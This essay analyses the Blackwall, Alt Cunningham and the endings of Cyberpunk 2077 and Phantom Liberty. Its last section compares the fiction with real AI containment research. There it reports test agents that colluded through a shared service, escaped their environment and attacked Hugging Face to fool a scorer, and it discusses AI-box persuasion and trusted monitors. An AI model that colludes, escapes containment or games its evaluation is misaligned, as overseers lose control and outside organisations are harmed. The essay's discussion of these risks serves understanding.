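"Somewhat Damaged", the mission set in Cynosure, takes away most of what the player has relied on. V arrives with Johnny and tries to use a terminal, but So Mi takes control of it. V has to find another way in and rides a lift down to a restricted area while Johnny questions V's motives. So Mi then cuts V off from both Johnny and Reed. V has to find two data terminals, Alpha and Bravo, while hiding from the Cerberus. The minimap and the markers that show where to go disappear.

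Paweł Sasko, the expansion's quest director, explained the design in a Twitter reply to a player, quoted by GamesRadar+. He called it "an intentional and targeted change of the genre" that would strengthen the story's impact. He described "deliberate removal of player guidance" and the slow loss of "all the safety tools", the last being the connection to Johnny.

The story explains only the loss of Johnny, which the writers set up early, when So Mi first switched him off. Sasko's team removed the map and markers to make the player feel lost.

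The models for the Cerberus sequence were the video game *Alien: Isolation*, in which the player hides from a creature they can't kill, and Shelob, the giant spider from *The Lord of the Rings*, according to the Polish site CHIP. Sasko told IGN that entering the bunker was like entering a monster's territory, and that the Cerberus hangs over the player much as Shelob does.

The CHIP article argues that taking away the player's abilities conveys the AIs' power better than having a character describe it, because players remember their own helplessness. It adds that this has to be rare, since a game that did it every few hours would only be annoying. Both points seem right. The mission is less convincing as a portrait of an intelligent enemy. The Cerberus is fast, armoured and relentless, but an animal with the same qualities would be nearly as frightening. The AIs' more distinctive ability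 is getting inside other people's systems, as So Mi does when she silences Johnny.

### The player's Blackwall weapons

A player who sides with Reed can leave with some of the same power. GameSpot explains where in Cynosure to find a Blackwall quickhack and the blueprint for a submachine gun called the Erebus. A quickhack is a ready-made attack that a netrunner uploads into somebody's implants, and this one comes with a cyberdeck, the Militech Canto Mk.6. A player who helps So Mi escape can get neither the gun nor the quickhack. Both weapons let the player reach through the Blackwall while moving around the city, and Destructoid's guide to them calls the barrier "clearly imperfect".

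V now does on a small scale what Myers did with So Mi, and for a similar reason. The weapons are effective, and their targets are the ones who suffer. So Mi loses her mind over years of reaching through the wall, but V seems to suffer nothing comparable from using the Canto repeatedly.

This could have a reason within the story, such as the implants that So Mi has and V doesn't. More likely, the designers didn't want to punish players for using a reward. So the equipment is poor evidence that anybody can use the wall's power safely.

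Alt's warning that the AIs will eventually get the physical "platform" they want is a late addition to the game. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, it comes in the mission "Changes", near the end of the main story, and only players who have acquired the Erebus or the Canto hear it. GamesRadar+ links the new dialogue to helping Reed but then granting So Mi's request. The two conditions overlap, because only players who helped Reed can get the equipment. The wiki's version is more specific, and it makes sense that Alt would raise the subject with someone carrying Blackwall technology.

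Alt doesn't say what a platform is. The Cerberus is one example, and the Maelstrom member's brain might have been another, but these are single cases, and she is talking about what the AIs could do on a large scale. Players have generally taken her to mean implants. One Reddit user quoted by GamesRadar+ expects the AIs to be able to "possess people like demons" once cyberware gets as advanced as So Mi's. Others thought the warning was setting up the sequel, which may be right but doesn't explain anything about the wall.

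The Relic fits Alt's warning even better, because it already puts an engram into a living brain. An AI that began as a weapon might not fit into a human brain at all, but a ghost very likely would. If Arasaka perfects the Relic for its customers, it will also have built much of what Alt says the AIs are waiting for.

Alt has her own interests, since V is about to give her access to Mikoshi. But she gains nothing obvious from the warning, and someone who wanted V to trust an AI would be unlikely to mention what the others are planning. Still, no scene in the game tests her prediction.

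### The wall in *Edgerunners*

The first series of *Edgerunners* (2022) already showed people crossing into the ruined Old Net on someone else's orders. Arasaka raised the heroine, Lucy, with other children and trained them to dive there for the same lost data the Voodoo Boys wanted. The children tried to escape together, but only Lucy got away.

*Edgerunners 2*, which came out on 20 October 2026, adds little or nothing about the wall. CD Projekt Red's synopsis mentions corporate secrets but not the wall, and the long plot summary in What's on Netflix's *Cyberpunk Edgerunners 2 Ending Explained & Does It Set Up Season 3?* doesn't mention it either. The only link is in GamesRadar+'s *Soulkiller returns in Cyberpunk*, which calls the new AI character, Capri, a "Blackwall-style AI". This seems to be a comparison of strength, since nobody in these accounts brings her out of the Old Net.

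Capri consists of several engrams joined on a chip, and her makers meant her to be a superweapon. What's on Netflix reports that Kang Tao created her to compete with Arasaka, while GamesRadar+ names Arasaka as her creator. Arasaka seems more likely, because the story opens with thieves stealing the chip from Arasaka, and What's on Netflix also reports that Arasaka kept a list of people to test such weapons on.

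According to The Cinemaholic's *Cyberpunk Edgerunners*, Capri was so powerful that her makers contained her by making her unable to function without a human host, who has to put her chip in their head. The AIs behind the Blackwall, by contrast, can act freely in the Old Net but lack bodies.

The restriction failed because hardly anyone was compatible, so Arasaka went looking for hosts. According to The Cinemaholic's account of the ending, Arasaka sent mercenaries after a young man known as D, and they wiped out his village before learning that he had been away. Arasaka shelved the project, but thieves took the chip and it ended up in D's head after all. It later passed to Talia, a member of Maelstrom, and Capri used her body to destroy parts of Night City.

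Capri at first seems to have overwritten Talia's mind, but according to Radio Times it was more like a temporary merger, in which Talia's anger at her father drove the destruction. When D removes the chip, Talia's mind returns, but so does the illness Capri had been holding off.

D and Capri then face the combined forces of three corporations. A huge explosion and a blackout follow, and something twinkles in the sky. The Cinemaholic speculates that Capri has escaped to a satellite she had been watching, perhaps taking an engram of D with her, though it notes that she isn't supposed to be able to exist without a host.

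### Who opens the way and who pays

| Crossing | Who opens the way | What they want | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting with Alt | The Voodoo Boys, with V as bait | AI allies and old data | The gang's netrunners or NetWatch's agents |
| The Maelstrom member | The gang member | An AI in their own brain | The gang member |
| Lucy's dives | Arasaka | Lost data | The children it trained |
| Songbird | President Myers | A weapon | So Mi, and others such as Slider |
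| Cynosure | So Mi | A connection to the Blackwall | So Mi and possibly V |
| The Erebus and the Canto | V | Firepower | The people V attacks |
| The blue-eyed people (unconfirmed) | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps Peralez and his wife |

In the three crossings that an organisation plans, somebody with power sends somebody with less across the wall. Placide is content for V to die in the mall, Myers keeps using So Mi while So Mi's mind fails, and Arasaka sends children. All three can order a crossing even if they believe the AIs are dangerous, because they expect the harm to fall on someone else. Placide is the one who miscalculates, since he can die himself if V sides with NetWatch.

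The Maelstrom member doesn't fit, because they took the risk themselves. Neither does So Mi at Cynosure, who by then has nobody above her and opens the connection because she is ill, hunted and has nowhere else to go.

Alt is a different kind of exception. The Voodoo Boys attract her attention, but she takes V across the wall and back herself. If she can do that whenever she likes, the wall restricts her much less than it does the others, and the gang only gave her a reason to come. Capri is also an exception, because she was never behind the wall and escaped from a company's storage.

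The blue-eyed people would be the most serious exception, if they exist, because AIs would be choosing the targets. They are hard to rule out because NetWatch agents hushed up some attacks, and nobody in the game explains how those attacks began. In some of them, AIs may have got through without human help. V can meet the people who cause breaches, so the player mostly sees those cases, which may be a poor guide to how often the wall fails by itself.

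## The ending in which V leaves with Alt

Alt Cunningham seems able to cross the Blackwall at will, but she needs help to get into Mikoshi, Arasaka's store of engrams, and V can bring her there. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction accurately describes the mission that ends most paths through *Cyberpunk 2077* as infecting Arasaka's systems with a rogue AI. V takes part for medical reasons.

### The bargain

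According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, Alt doesn't regard V's condition as her problem until V and Johnny propose taking her to Mikoshi, which has the technology she would need. She then explains that if they destroy Mikoshi, she could try the Soulkiller procedure on V. "Could try" is the wiki's paraphrase, but if it is close to what she says, she never guarantees a cure.

Alt also gets her side of the deal first, since V has to get her into Mikoshi before she can help, and after that V cannot make her keep her word. V accepts because the alternatives are poor. Arasaka, which also offers help, made the chip that caused the problem.

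The wiki doesn't explain what Alt wants Mikoshi for, and V seems to agree without finding out. Alt has good reason to hate Mikoshi, since it holds people Arasaka trapped using her own program. She may also want more computing power, or the minds themselves.

### The raid on Mikoshi

The last part of the game begins after V meets Hanako Arasaka, who offers V a deal. V sits on a rooftop with Johnny and decides whom to call. V can call Panam Palmer, whose nomad clan, the Aldecaldos, lives outside the city. In that case, V takes pills that keep Johnny quiet and leads the attack in person. V can also choose Rogue, the mercenary who helped Johnny storm Arasaka in 2013. According to Push Square's guide to the endings, V confirms that choice by taking pseudoendotrizine, which gives Johnny control of the body for the raid. RPG Site's *Cyberpunk 2077 Endings guide* adds that the player must first finish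 three side quests about Johnny and Rogue.

A player who does neither can find a third way in. According to Destructoid's *Cyberpunk 2077 Johnny Silverhand Ending*, if V hesitates for about three minutes, Johnny suggests that the two of them storm the tower alone. If V dies on the way, the credits roll.

All three routes lead to the access point beneath Arasaka Tower. On the nomads' route, according to the Gamer Guides walkthrough, the clan's leader, Saul, uses a terminal to find where V has to "install" Alt. Alt can't do this from the Net, so armed people have to do it for her in person, much as a netrunner in 2045 had to walk up to a server and plug in.

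Once Alt controls the tower, she kills every employee in the area around Mikoshi and warns V that an elite soldier is coming. The soldier is Adam Smasher, the cyborg who ambushed Johnny's team in 2023. V's party has also been shooting its way through the building, but it mostly fights people who shoot back, while the staff around Mikoshi presumably included technicians. The killings are also the first thing Alt does with real power on the human side of the Blackwall, and nobody asked her to carry them out.

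### The people in Mikoshi

Alt then destroys the virtual space inside Mikoshi and, according to the wiki, forces "all the occupants to merge with her". Nothing suggests that she consulted the occupants, who included paying clients of Secure Your Soul and Soulkiller victims who had never agreed to be there.

One of the victims may be V's best friend, Jackie Welles, who dies during the theft of the Relic. V decides where to send his body, and TV Tropes reports that unless it goes to his mother, Arasaka takes it and V meets a construct of Jackie on entering Mikoshi. This is hard to reconcile with the wiki's order of events, in which Alt merges with the occupants before V reaches the access point. The merging may take time, or something recognisable as Jackie may survive it. Either way, V has delivered him to Alt without knowing that he was there.

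The victims were already prisoners of Arasaka, which extracted data even from the engrams of its paying clients and would hardly have treated the others better. Ending that captivity was good, but forcing the prisoners to merge is harder to justify. Alt could have asked them first, and in the tabletop game her Ghost World gave Soulkiller's victims a refuge where they could go on as themselves. Decades among other AIs may have changed her, or the AI may be right that it was never Alt. The video game's writers may also not have been thinking about the Ghost World.

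### Six months

At the access point, Alt tells V to submerge themselves before plugging in, so that V won't burn up, and then uses Soulkiller on V. Gamepressure describes the next scene on Rogue's route, where Johnny connects instead of V. He wakes on the roof above the clinic of Viktor, V's doctor, picks up a necklace with a bullet on it, and then meets V and Alt in cyberspace. Alt has separated V's mind from Johnny's, and both are now engrams. V worries about surviving the transfer back.

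Alt returns and tells V that the separation has worked, but that she hadn't taken V's body into account. The Relic and the drugs have changed it, its immune system is weak, and it no longer accepts V. If she writes V's engram back, V will have about six months to live. The body would accept Johnny without difficulty.

Alt is probably telling the truth about V's body, since Arasaka, her enemy, reaches the same diagnosis. In the ending in which V sides with Hanako, Arasaka's doctors remove the Relic and find that V is still dying, because the chip has rewritten V's brain beyond repair.

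It is unclear when Alt knew. She had a reason to keep quiet, because if she had told V at the start, V might have looked for a cure elsewhere and Alt would have lost her way into Mikoshi. But she had also been an engram without a body for 64 years, and might easily have forgotten how much one matters. Gamepressure's walkthrough says that she "forgot", which is its author's interpretation of the scene. Neither explanation should reassure V, who is about to trust her with their whole mind.

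### The bridge and the well

Only one engram can have the body, and Alt asks the other to go back with her beyond the Blackwall. On the nomads' route, V decides which engram gets the body. According to Gamer Guides, the player gives it up by choosing the line "Body's Johnny's". The player then walks to one of two exits, a bridge or a well.

The bridge leads to Alt and the well leads back to the body, but the player controls V on Panam's route and Johnny on Rogue's. The same exit therefore leads to different epilogues, which makes guides to this scene seem to contradict each other. For Johnny to keep the body, Game8 tells players who came with Panam to cross the bridge and those who came with Rogue to enter the well.

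So V doesn't always choose to leave. V lent Johnny the body for the raid, and afterward Johnny can send V's engram into cyberspace and keep the body. V may well approve, since the two have become close by then, but Johnny makes the decision and benefits from it.

V has sensible reasons to go when the choice is V's own. The body will last only months with V in it but perhaps decades with Johnny, so giving it up adds far more life than V loses. Johnny has also learned over the game to care about somebody other than himself, and he would get a chance to act on that.

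### Temperance

The epilogue is called "New Dawn Fades", and players usually call the ending "Temperance", after its tarot card. Johnny wakes up in V's body in a Night City flat. He picks up a bus ticket and a small bag, then asks his neighbour Steve for a lift to a music shop. The salesman offers him a cheap guitar, but Johnny says he can pay for a proper electric one and chooses between two in the back room.

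Steve then drives him to the cemetery. Johnny finds V's niche in the columbarium wall and leaves the bullet necklace in it. If Rogue took part in the raid, she also has a memorial there, where he leaves the gun she dropped while fighting Smasher. He thanks Steve, sends him home, and boards a bus out of Night City.

In *Never Fade Away*, an Italian article on the game's treatment of transhumanism, Montanari (2025) quotes part of Johnny's farewell to V. Johnny says he couldn't forget V because "I'm wearin' your goddamn face", and that he is wiser now and doesn't plan to waste it. Montanari observes that in every epilogue except the suicide, whoever keeps the body feels empty and incomplete. Johnny's epilogue supports this, since he once wanted to blow up Arasaka but now visits V's grave and leaves quietly on a bus.

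The epilogue doesn't show what happens to V. On the nomads' route, the player controls V through the raid and even through Soulkiller, which makes it feel as if the engram is still V. That control ends at the bridge, where the player becomes Johnny. Few players reach this ending, judging by its achievement, which Gamer Guides lists with a rarity of 0.75%.

### Which endings let Alt in

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts six possible epilogues in the original release. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Cyberpunk 2077's new ending is its most heartbreaking, and worth returning for* counts four endings to *Phantom Liberty*'s own story, besides the new ending that the expansion adds to the main game. Those four end So Mi's story but not V's, so V can return to the main plot afterwards. The tarot card names in the table are the usual ones.

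| Ending | Does Alt get into Mikoshi? | What becomes of V's mind |
|---|---|---|
| The Devil, V signs Arasaka's contract | No | Arasaka stores V as an engram in Mikoshi |
| The Devil, V refuses the contract | No | V keeps the body, without the Relic, and is still dying |
| The Star, with the nomads | Yes | Soulkiller turns V into an engram and Alt writes it back. V leaves the city with about six months to live |
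| The Sun | Yes | The same, but V stays, becomes a legend and takes a job in space |
| Temperance | Yes | V remains an engram and goes with Alt. Johnny keeps the body |
| V dies during the solo raid | Depends on how far V gets | V dies |
| Suicide on the rooftop | No | V dies |
| The Tower, added by *Phantom Liberty* | No | Surgeons remove the Relic and delete Johnny. V wakes two years later, unable to use combat implants |
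| *Phantom Liberty*: So Mi leaves for the Moon | Not at this point | V still shares the body with Johnny and has no cure |
| *Phantom Liberty*: V helps So Mi, then hands her to Reed at the spaceport | Not at this point | The same, but V can now accept the cure that leads to The Tower |
| *Phantom Liberty*: V sides with Reed, then kills So Mi at her request | Not at this point | V still shares the body with Johnny and has no cure |
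| *Phantom Liberty*: V sides with Reed and hands So Mi over | Not at this point | The same, but V can now accept the cure that leads to The Tower |

V's final choice makes almost no difference to Alt's power. In the Star, the Sun and Temperance, she has already taken over the tower and absorbed the minds stored in Mikoshi by the time she asks who will go with her. She then gets one more engram, which is V in Temperance and Johnny in the other two endings. V might be the more useful companion, or Johnny might matter more to her because of their past, but either adds little to what she took from Mikoshi.

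The order of events comes from the wiki's summary and could be slightly wrong. An error wouldn't change the conclusion much, because the well and the bridge are both inside Mikoshi, and nobody reaches them without first letting Alt in.

The decision that does affect Alt comes earlier, on the rooftop or when V accepts the government's operation. Players are probably not thinking about her then, because they are choosing which friends to put in danger and whether to trust Arasaka or Reed. V can therefore greatly benefit an AI as a side effect of asking Panam for help.

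V can leave with Alt even if the solo raid fails. If Smasher kills V, Alt already controls the tower, and according to the wiki she may no longer need V. The credits roll before the game shows whether she does.

The game's tarot quest separates the endings in the same way. According to Moyzhes and Sebag, Misty, who runs an esoteric shop, reads the cards and tells V that four endings are possible: the Devil, the Star, Temperance and the Sun. A further card, Judgement, appears only during the final mission, and never when V sides with Arasaka or commits suicide. Among the original endings, then, V finds Judgement on exactly the paths that bring Alt into Mikoshi. In the traditional tarot deck, the card shows the dead rising from their graves when an angel blows a trumpet. The card's placement may be deliberate, or the designers may have just put a collectible on the way to the access point.

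In *Monuments to Futility*, the critic Pao Yumol complains that the choices in *Phantom Liberty* and the main game "still amount to little" because the corporations carry on as before. That is a fair description of the last choice in Mikoshi, which mainly concerns V, Johnny and the people who love them. It fits the earlier choice less well, because that choice decides whether hundreds or thousands of stored people (no source gives a number) stay in Arasaka's possession or become part of Alt. The player never sees the consequences.

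### Merger, death, escape or absorption

Alt asks either V or Johnny to go with her, but the game never shows what that involves. Players have to work it out for themselves, and each interpretation has some merit.

Going with Alt could be a merger of human and machine in which V becomes part of something greater. Alt is able to do this, as she has just merged with everyone in Mikoshi. Gamepressure writes that if Johnny leaves, he "becomes part of its code". The ending's tarot card, Temperance, also suits this reading because it traditionally shows an angel pouring liquid from one cup into another. The writers also knew *Neuromancer*, which ends with two AIs becoming one.

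Each of these clues is ambiguous. The "its" in Gamepressure's sentence seems to refer to the cyberspace behind the Blackwall, or to the Blackwall itself, not to Alt. The card could equally represent V and Johnny, whose minds have been mixing, or a mind poured from one body to another. Moyzhes and Sebag argue that the game deliberately keeps the cards' meanings open.

Even if V does merge with Alt, V would be one more mind added to all those from Mikoshi, and so would have little say in what the whole did next. The accounts of *Edgerunners 2* describe Capri as a single character and don't mention any of the people whose engrams make her up surviving as individuals.

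Scholarship on the game's transhumanism is also sceptical of the idea. Montanari discusses the inventor and transhumanist Ray Kurzweil, who imagined moving a mind out of the brain. Drawing on about 150 hours of play, Montanari finds no transcendence and no new species in Night City. Despite their implants, its people still want new cars, better jobs, sex and prestige. His conclusion is convincing about the city, but it doesn't cover Alt, who lives elsewhere. She began as a human mind, no longer cares about any of those things, and is the closest the game comes to what transhumanists hope for. His argument therefore counts against merger as a cure for Night City's problems, but leaves open whether V could become something like her.

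The ending can be read as V's death. Johnny mourns V at a grave, and Alt admits that the procedure kills V. If an engram is only a copy, V died at the access point. Reid McCarter, writing in Bullet Points Monthly (2023), gives the best reason to find the ending moving on this reading. He quotes an exchange in which a woman who lives on as a digital construct (he doesn't name her, but she is probably Alt) describes the urge to survive as an "animal instinct" that has outlasted her flesh. Somebody answers that denying the instinct is human too. McCarter concludes that sacrifice may be the only way to protect the value of the life we have. He is writing mainly about *Phantom Liberty*, but V's gift of the body to Johnny is a clearer example of his point than anything in the expansion.

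If Soulkiller is death, as this reading holds, V also dies in the Star and the Sun, where a copy goes home in the body. Yet nobody describes those as endings in which V dies at the access point, so Temperance must differ in what happens afterwards. The grave is also weak evidence, because Alt has a memorial niche in the same columbarium even though she has just taken over Arasaka Tower.

Leaving with Alt can be read as an escape. V's body has six months left, and an engram has no such limit. Arasaka also offers V life as an engram, in the Devil ending, but TV Tropes points out that engrams have no legal rights there, so V would in effect become company property. Beyond the Blackwall, V would at least be out of Arasaka's reach. Alt also has no evident need to lie, since she asks for whichever of V and Johnny does not take the body, and so gets someone either way. Misty tells V shortly before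 the end, in a line Montanari quotes, that "we each become someone new" every minute of every day, and that people should fear only what they might change into. By that reasoning, becoming an engram might be no worse for V than becoming a legend with months to live.

The other side of the wall may also be less hostile than NetWatch claims. PC Gamer's *There's a bunch of secret dialogue in Cyberpunk 2077's main quest* notes that the game hints that Delamain, the AI that runs Night City's taxi company, came from beyond the Blackwall. Delamain is content to observe humanity and drive people around.

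But life in the Old Net is dangerous for an engram. Alt's engram stayed sane only by holding on to her image, and Alt has just destroyed Mikoshi, which would have protected V's engram. V would arrive with no experience and depend entirely on the goodwill of a powerful stranger, so leaving with Alt isn't much of an escape.

The ending can be read as Alt absorbing V on unequal terms. On this reading, V is the last person from Mikoshi whom Alt takes in, and differs from the rest only in having been asked. Alt has already absorbed the engrams she could control, and she told V about the condition of V's body only after V had done everything Alt needed. V can refuse, but would then have six months to live, or no body at all if Johnny goes back instead.

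Alt's vocabulary doesn't suggest a partner. In the extra dialogue for players with Blackwall weapons, as PC Gamer quotes it, she calls the human world "your reality" and the other AIs "them". By her account she belongs to neither group, and she seems to feel responsible for neither. This is mildly encouraging for V, who at least wouldn't be joining the side that wants bodies. But V also can't predict her conduct from what humans or other AIs do, because no one else shares whatever standards she has.

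Alt treated V and Johnny differently from everyone else in Mikoshi, which weakens the case that she takes people regardless of their wishes. She could presumably have absorbed both as soon as Soulkiller had separated them. Instead she did as she had promised, explained the problem, and let them decide which of them would go with her. Perhaps she keeps her bargains but feels no obligation to anyone she hasn't bargained with. But V's bargain covered only the separation and the return to the body, not what happens to V beyond the Blackwall.

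V's most convincing reason to cross the bridge is to escape, but Alt is more likely to absorb V if she treats V as she treated the others. The choice can still be reasonable, because the alternative is only six more months as V, and crossing gives Johnny a life whatever happens to V.

None of the four readings gives much weight to Johnny, the body's new owner, but Chris Lay's *Cyberpunk 2077 as Philosophy* (2021) offers a way to do so. Lay argues that the game mostly advises against violent revolution and in favour of spiritual health and closer relationships. The raid on Mikoshi is as violent as anything in the game, so the route to this ending fits his argument awkwardly. The epilogue fits it well, because Johnny gives up his war with Arasaka, says goodbye to his friends and is kind to his neighbour. V's part is harder to reconcile with it, since going with Alt means leaving everybody V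 knows. The Star, in which V rides off with Panam's clan, is closer to what Lay recommends, although GameSpot's *Best Of 2023* finds its hope shallow unless V and Panam are a couple.

Critics have reached similar conclusions about the Tower, the ending that *Phantom Liberty* added. It is the only ending in which V is cured, and Kotaku Australia's *Phantom Liberty's New Ending Is the Perfect Coda to Cyberpunk 2077* (2023) points out that V has to betray Songbird to get the cure. McCarter thinks it may be the saddest ending, because V survives to find that most old friends have moved on. V keeps the body and loses Johnny, which is nearly the reverse of Temperance, where V gives Johnny the body and loses everything else.

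### No canonical ending

CD Projekt Red hasn't chosen among these outcomes, even in *Edgerunners 2*. According to GamesRadar+, the company's loremaster, Patrick Mills, places the series in 2078, a year after the game, so the state of Arasaka, Mikoshi and Alt ought to matter to it. Bartosz Sztybor, who writes the series, said "we don't want to set a canon ending". He and the company's lore team discussed many times how to satisfy all the endings at once. The series stays vague enough that V could have taken any of the options available before the assault on Arasaka.

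Prima Games' *How to get all endings and epilogues in Cyberpunk 2077 2.0* explains that after an epilogue, the player returns to the point before the meeting with Hanako, with a souvenir such as Johnny's sunglasses or a nomad's jacket. V hasn't let Alt in yet and can choose differently. Destructoid notes that V's illness has no timer, so the player can put off the last mission indefinitely.

This policy is fair to players, but it makes Yumol's complaint partly true by design. If a story set in 2078 has to work whether or not Alt emptied Mikoshi, emptying it can't have had effects that everyone in Night City would notice. Arasaka has to be strong enough to send mercenaries after a host for Capri, and Alt can't be doing anything conspicuous with those minds. The writers would need to keep her out of sight even if she were dangerous, so her lack of visible activity isn't evidence that she is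 harmless.

CD Projekt Red does rule some things out. GamesRadar+ reports that it refused to let Studio Trigger raze Night City in the new series. Sztybor said that comic books and other works will "probably reveal the state of the world" after the game, but repeated that the company is not settling on one ending.

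## How far the story matches arguments about containing real AI

The Blackwall limits where the rogue AIs can go but does not change their aims. Researchers who worry about real AI have long argued that such a barrier can only be a temporary measure. Much of what happens around the Blackwall fits that argument, although how the AIs got loose has little to do with it.

### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

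The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main distinction, between capability control and motivation selection, in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that might become much cleverer than people. Capability control limits what an AI can do, for example by sealing it off from the world, deliberately keeping it weak, or setting alarms that shut it down if it misbehaves. Motivation selection means giving the AI aims that would make it safe without those limits. Bostrom thought capability control could help only for a while, and that anyone who didn't mean to lock the AI up forever would have to get its aims right.

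A sealed AI is useful only if something comes out, such as advice or software, and whatever comes out can affect the world. Its keepers have to foresee every way the AI could exploit that output, and a cleverer AI will find more ways. They also have a reason to let more out, since they built the AI for its answers. So the barrier tends to weaken as the AI becomes more dangerous.

A barrier also depends on the people guarding it. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with two volunteers who were confident that they would never release one, and both let him out. He hasn't published the conversations, and two people playing a game are weak evidence about guards with something real at stake, but the results make it hard to be sure that a determined guard is enough.

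The 2024 survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* also lists the manipulation of human overseers among the weaknesses of confinement. It notes that nobody has proved people can safely control very advanced AI, and treats confinement as a setting for testing and developing other safety properties. Even people who are hopeful about giving AI the right aims tend to accept these limits. One commenter on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called containing an AI as it grows more intelligent "likely a fraught exercise".

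The newsletter Virtual Intelligence took the opposite view in August 2026. It argues that safety researchers have never defended their premise that advanced systems will develop preferences that need aligning with human values. It says researchers should control what goes into and comes out of these systems, and learn from biosafety and nuclear non-proliferation. Biosafety is a poor model for an AI that can plan, because a virus can't study its containment and work out how to escape. Non-proliferation is a better model because its inspectors, like NetWatch, mostly watch people who want the dangerous material.

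### The attack on Hugging Face

A case in July 2026 involved both halves of Bostrom's distinction. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves, broke out of the environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the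 attack.

The agents had already learned to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took a week to realise what its agents had done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. OpenAI found the evidence against its agents on 20 July and publicly took responsibility a day later.

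According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report traces the unexpected messages between agents back to May. The security news site CyberScoop reported that the company concluded its alignment had failed as much as its security. Alignment means making an AI's aims match what people intend, so OpenAI was admitting to a failure on both sides of Bostrom's distinction.

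Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if those systems have bad aims. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text. They spent six days at the company and relied on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the exact numbers may be a little off. Their account of the motive is better supported, because they could read the written reasoning of the agents they studied.

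### Who opens the barrier

In the fiction, it is usually people who open the Blackwall, which fits the argument that an AI's keepers may release it because they want what it can give them. President Myers, who wanted a weapon, is a good example. Yudkowsky's experiment was about whether an AI could persuade its guard to release it, but Myers and the Voodoo Boys need no persuading. Alt is closer to the AI in that experiment when she offers the dying V a cure, which V can't verify, in return for access to Mikoshi.

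At OpenAI, the agents found the way out themselves, without anyone deliberately opening it, although the company ran the models without the safeguards it uses in its public products and monitored them poorly. This is closer to the attacks that NetWatch hushes up, in which AIs may get through without human help. *Cyberpunk 2077* never shows one of these attacks from the inside.

The agents also cooperated much better than the AIs of the Old Net seem to. They divided up the work, and some joined experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the rest. In the tabletop game, the older rogues stole each other's computers. The game's writers may have underestimated how easily copies of the same few programs, all stuck on similar problems, would work together.

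### An AI that guards against AIs

Having an AI guard the Blackwall is less fanciful than it may have seemed in 2020. In 2023, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed that a weaker model, which people have good reason to trust, should check the work of a stronger one that might be trying to cheat. People can't read everything a busy AI produces, but they can examine the cases the weaker model rates most suspicious.

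The guard is trusted largely because it is weak, but the Blackwall has to be clever enough to recognise very clever AIs, so it could become dangerous itself, as the Voodoo Boys predict. Redwood's researchers test their arrangements by having a team try to beat them, with the strong model acting as the attacker. V never hears of NetWatch doing anything similar, and Mosley's opinion of the wall suggests that the results would be bad.

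Companies already use AI models to monitor the training of other AI models. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that relays reporting by Fortune, they run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on AI to set up and monitor them. People may see a model's scores rise without noticing the bad habits it picks up.

The Voodoo Boys worry that a guard will turn on its makers, but Hugging Face had a different problem. Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders, told the Slush conference in Helsinki that the closed AI models it tried wouldn't help analyse the attack because their safety restrictions blocked the subject. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company had to switch to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. Wolf also said that the agents had stolen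 no critical data.

### What the wall buys time for

Alt's warning to players with Blackwall weapons is the clearest statement in the game that the wall only delays the AIs. She says that primitive technology holds them back only for now. Playtech's *Dezvoltatorii Cyberpunk 2077 au anticipat totul* gives a further line in Romanian, in which she says V will speed up the change by carrying something that belongs to the AIs.

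Bostrom mainly worries that an AI will improve until the barrier can't hold it. In Alt's version, the technology outside also improves, which gives the AIs more to use once they are out. Both could be true, but hers is easy to overlook when people judge a barrier only by how well it is built. A firewall may become inadequate once everybody has a computer in their head.

A temporary barrier is valuable only if people use the time it gives them. In Bostrom's view, they should use it to learn how to shape an AI's aims, but NetWatch uses it for patrols, publicity and concealing attacks. OpenAI could at least stop its own work, and it later shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems, and suspended the training of its most advanced systems. NetWatch can't suspend the military AIs, which keep developing however long the wall holds.

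### Sabotage, former humans and a lost region

In the usual argument about containment, a developer with reasonable intentions builds a capable AI, its aims turn out slightly wrong, and it pursues them in ways nobody wanted. The DataKrash instead begins with sabotage. Bartmoss released the R.A.B.I.D.S. deliberately, and the AIs they freed were weapons before they mutated. A sensible lesson from the story would be to keep such weapons out of reach or not build them. That is worthwhile, but it would not have stopped the agents at OpenAI, which nobody had sabotaged or told to attack Hugging Face.

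The accidental AIs of the tabletop game are a better match. A mind appeared in Microtech's tactical simulator with aims no designer had chosen. Today's developers build AI on purpose, but they shape its aims indirectly, through training, and the result can surprise them. The White Rabbit Report's *The Hugging Face Incident* makes the related point that the attack required neither hatred nor a wish to dominate. As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing grade, whereas the AIs beyond the Blackwall want bodies in the human world.

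Some of the minds behind the Blackwall were once human, which complicates the case for the wall. Bostrom considered getting good motives by starting with a mind that already had them, such as a human's, and making it more capable, but he worried that the motives might change along the way. Alt illustrates that worry. She was a person with ordinary loyalties, and after decades among AIs she kills the staff around Mikoshi and absorbs its prisoners.

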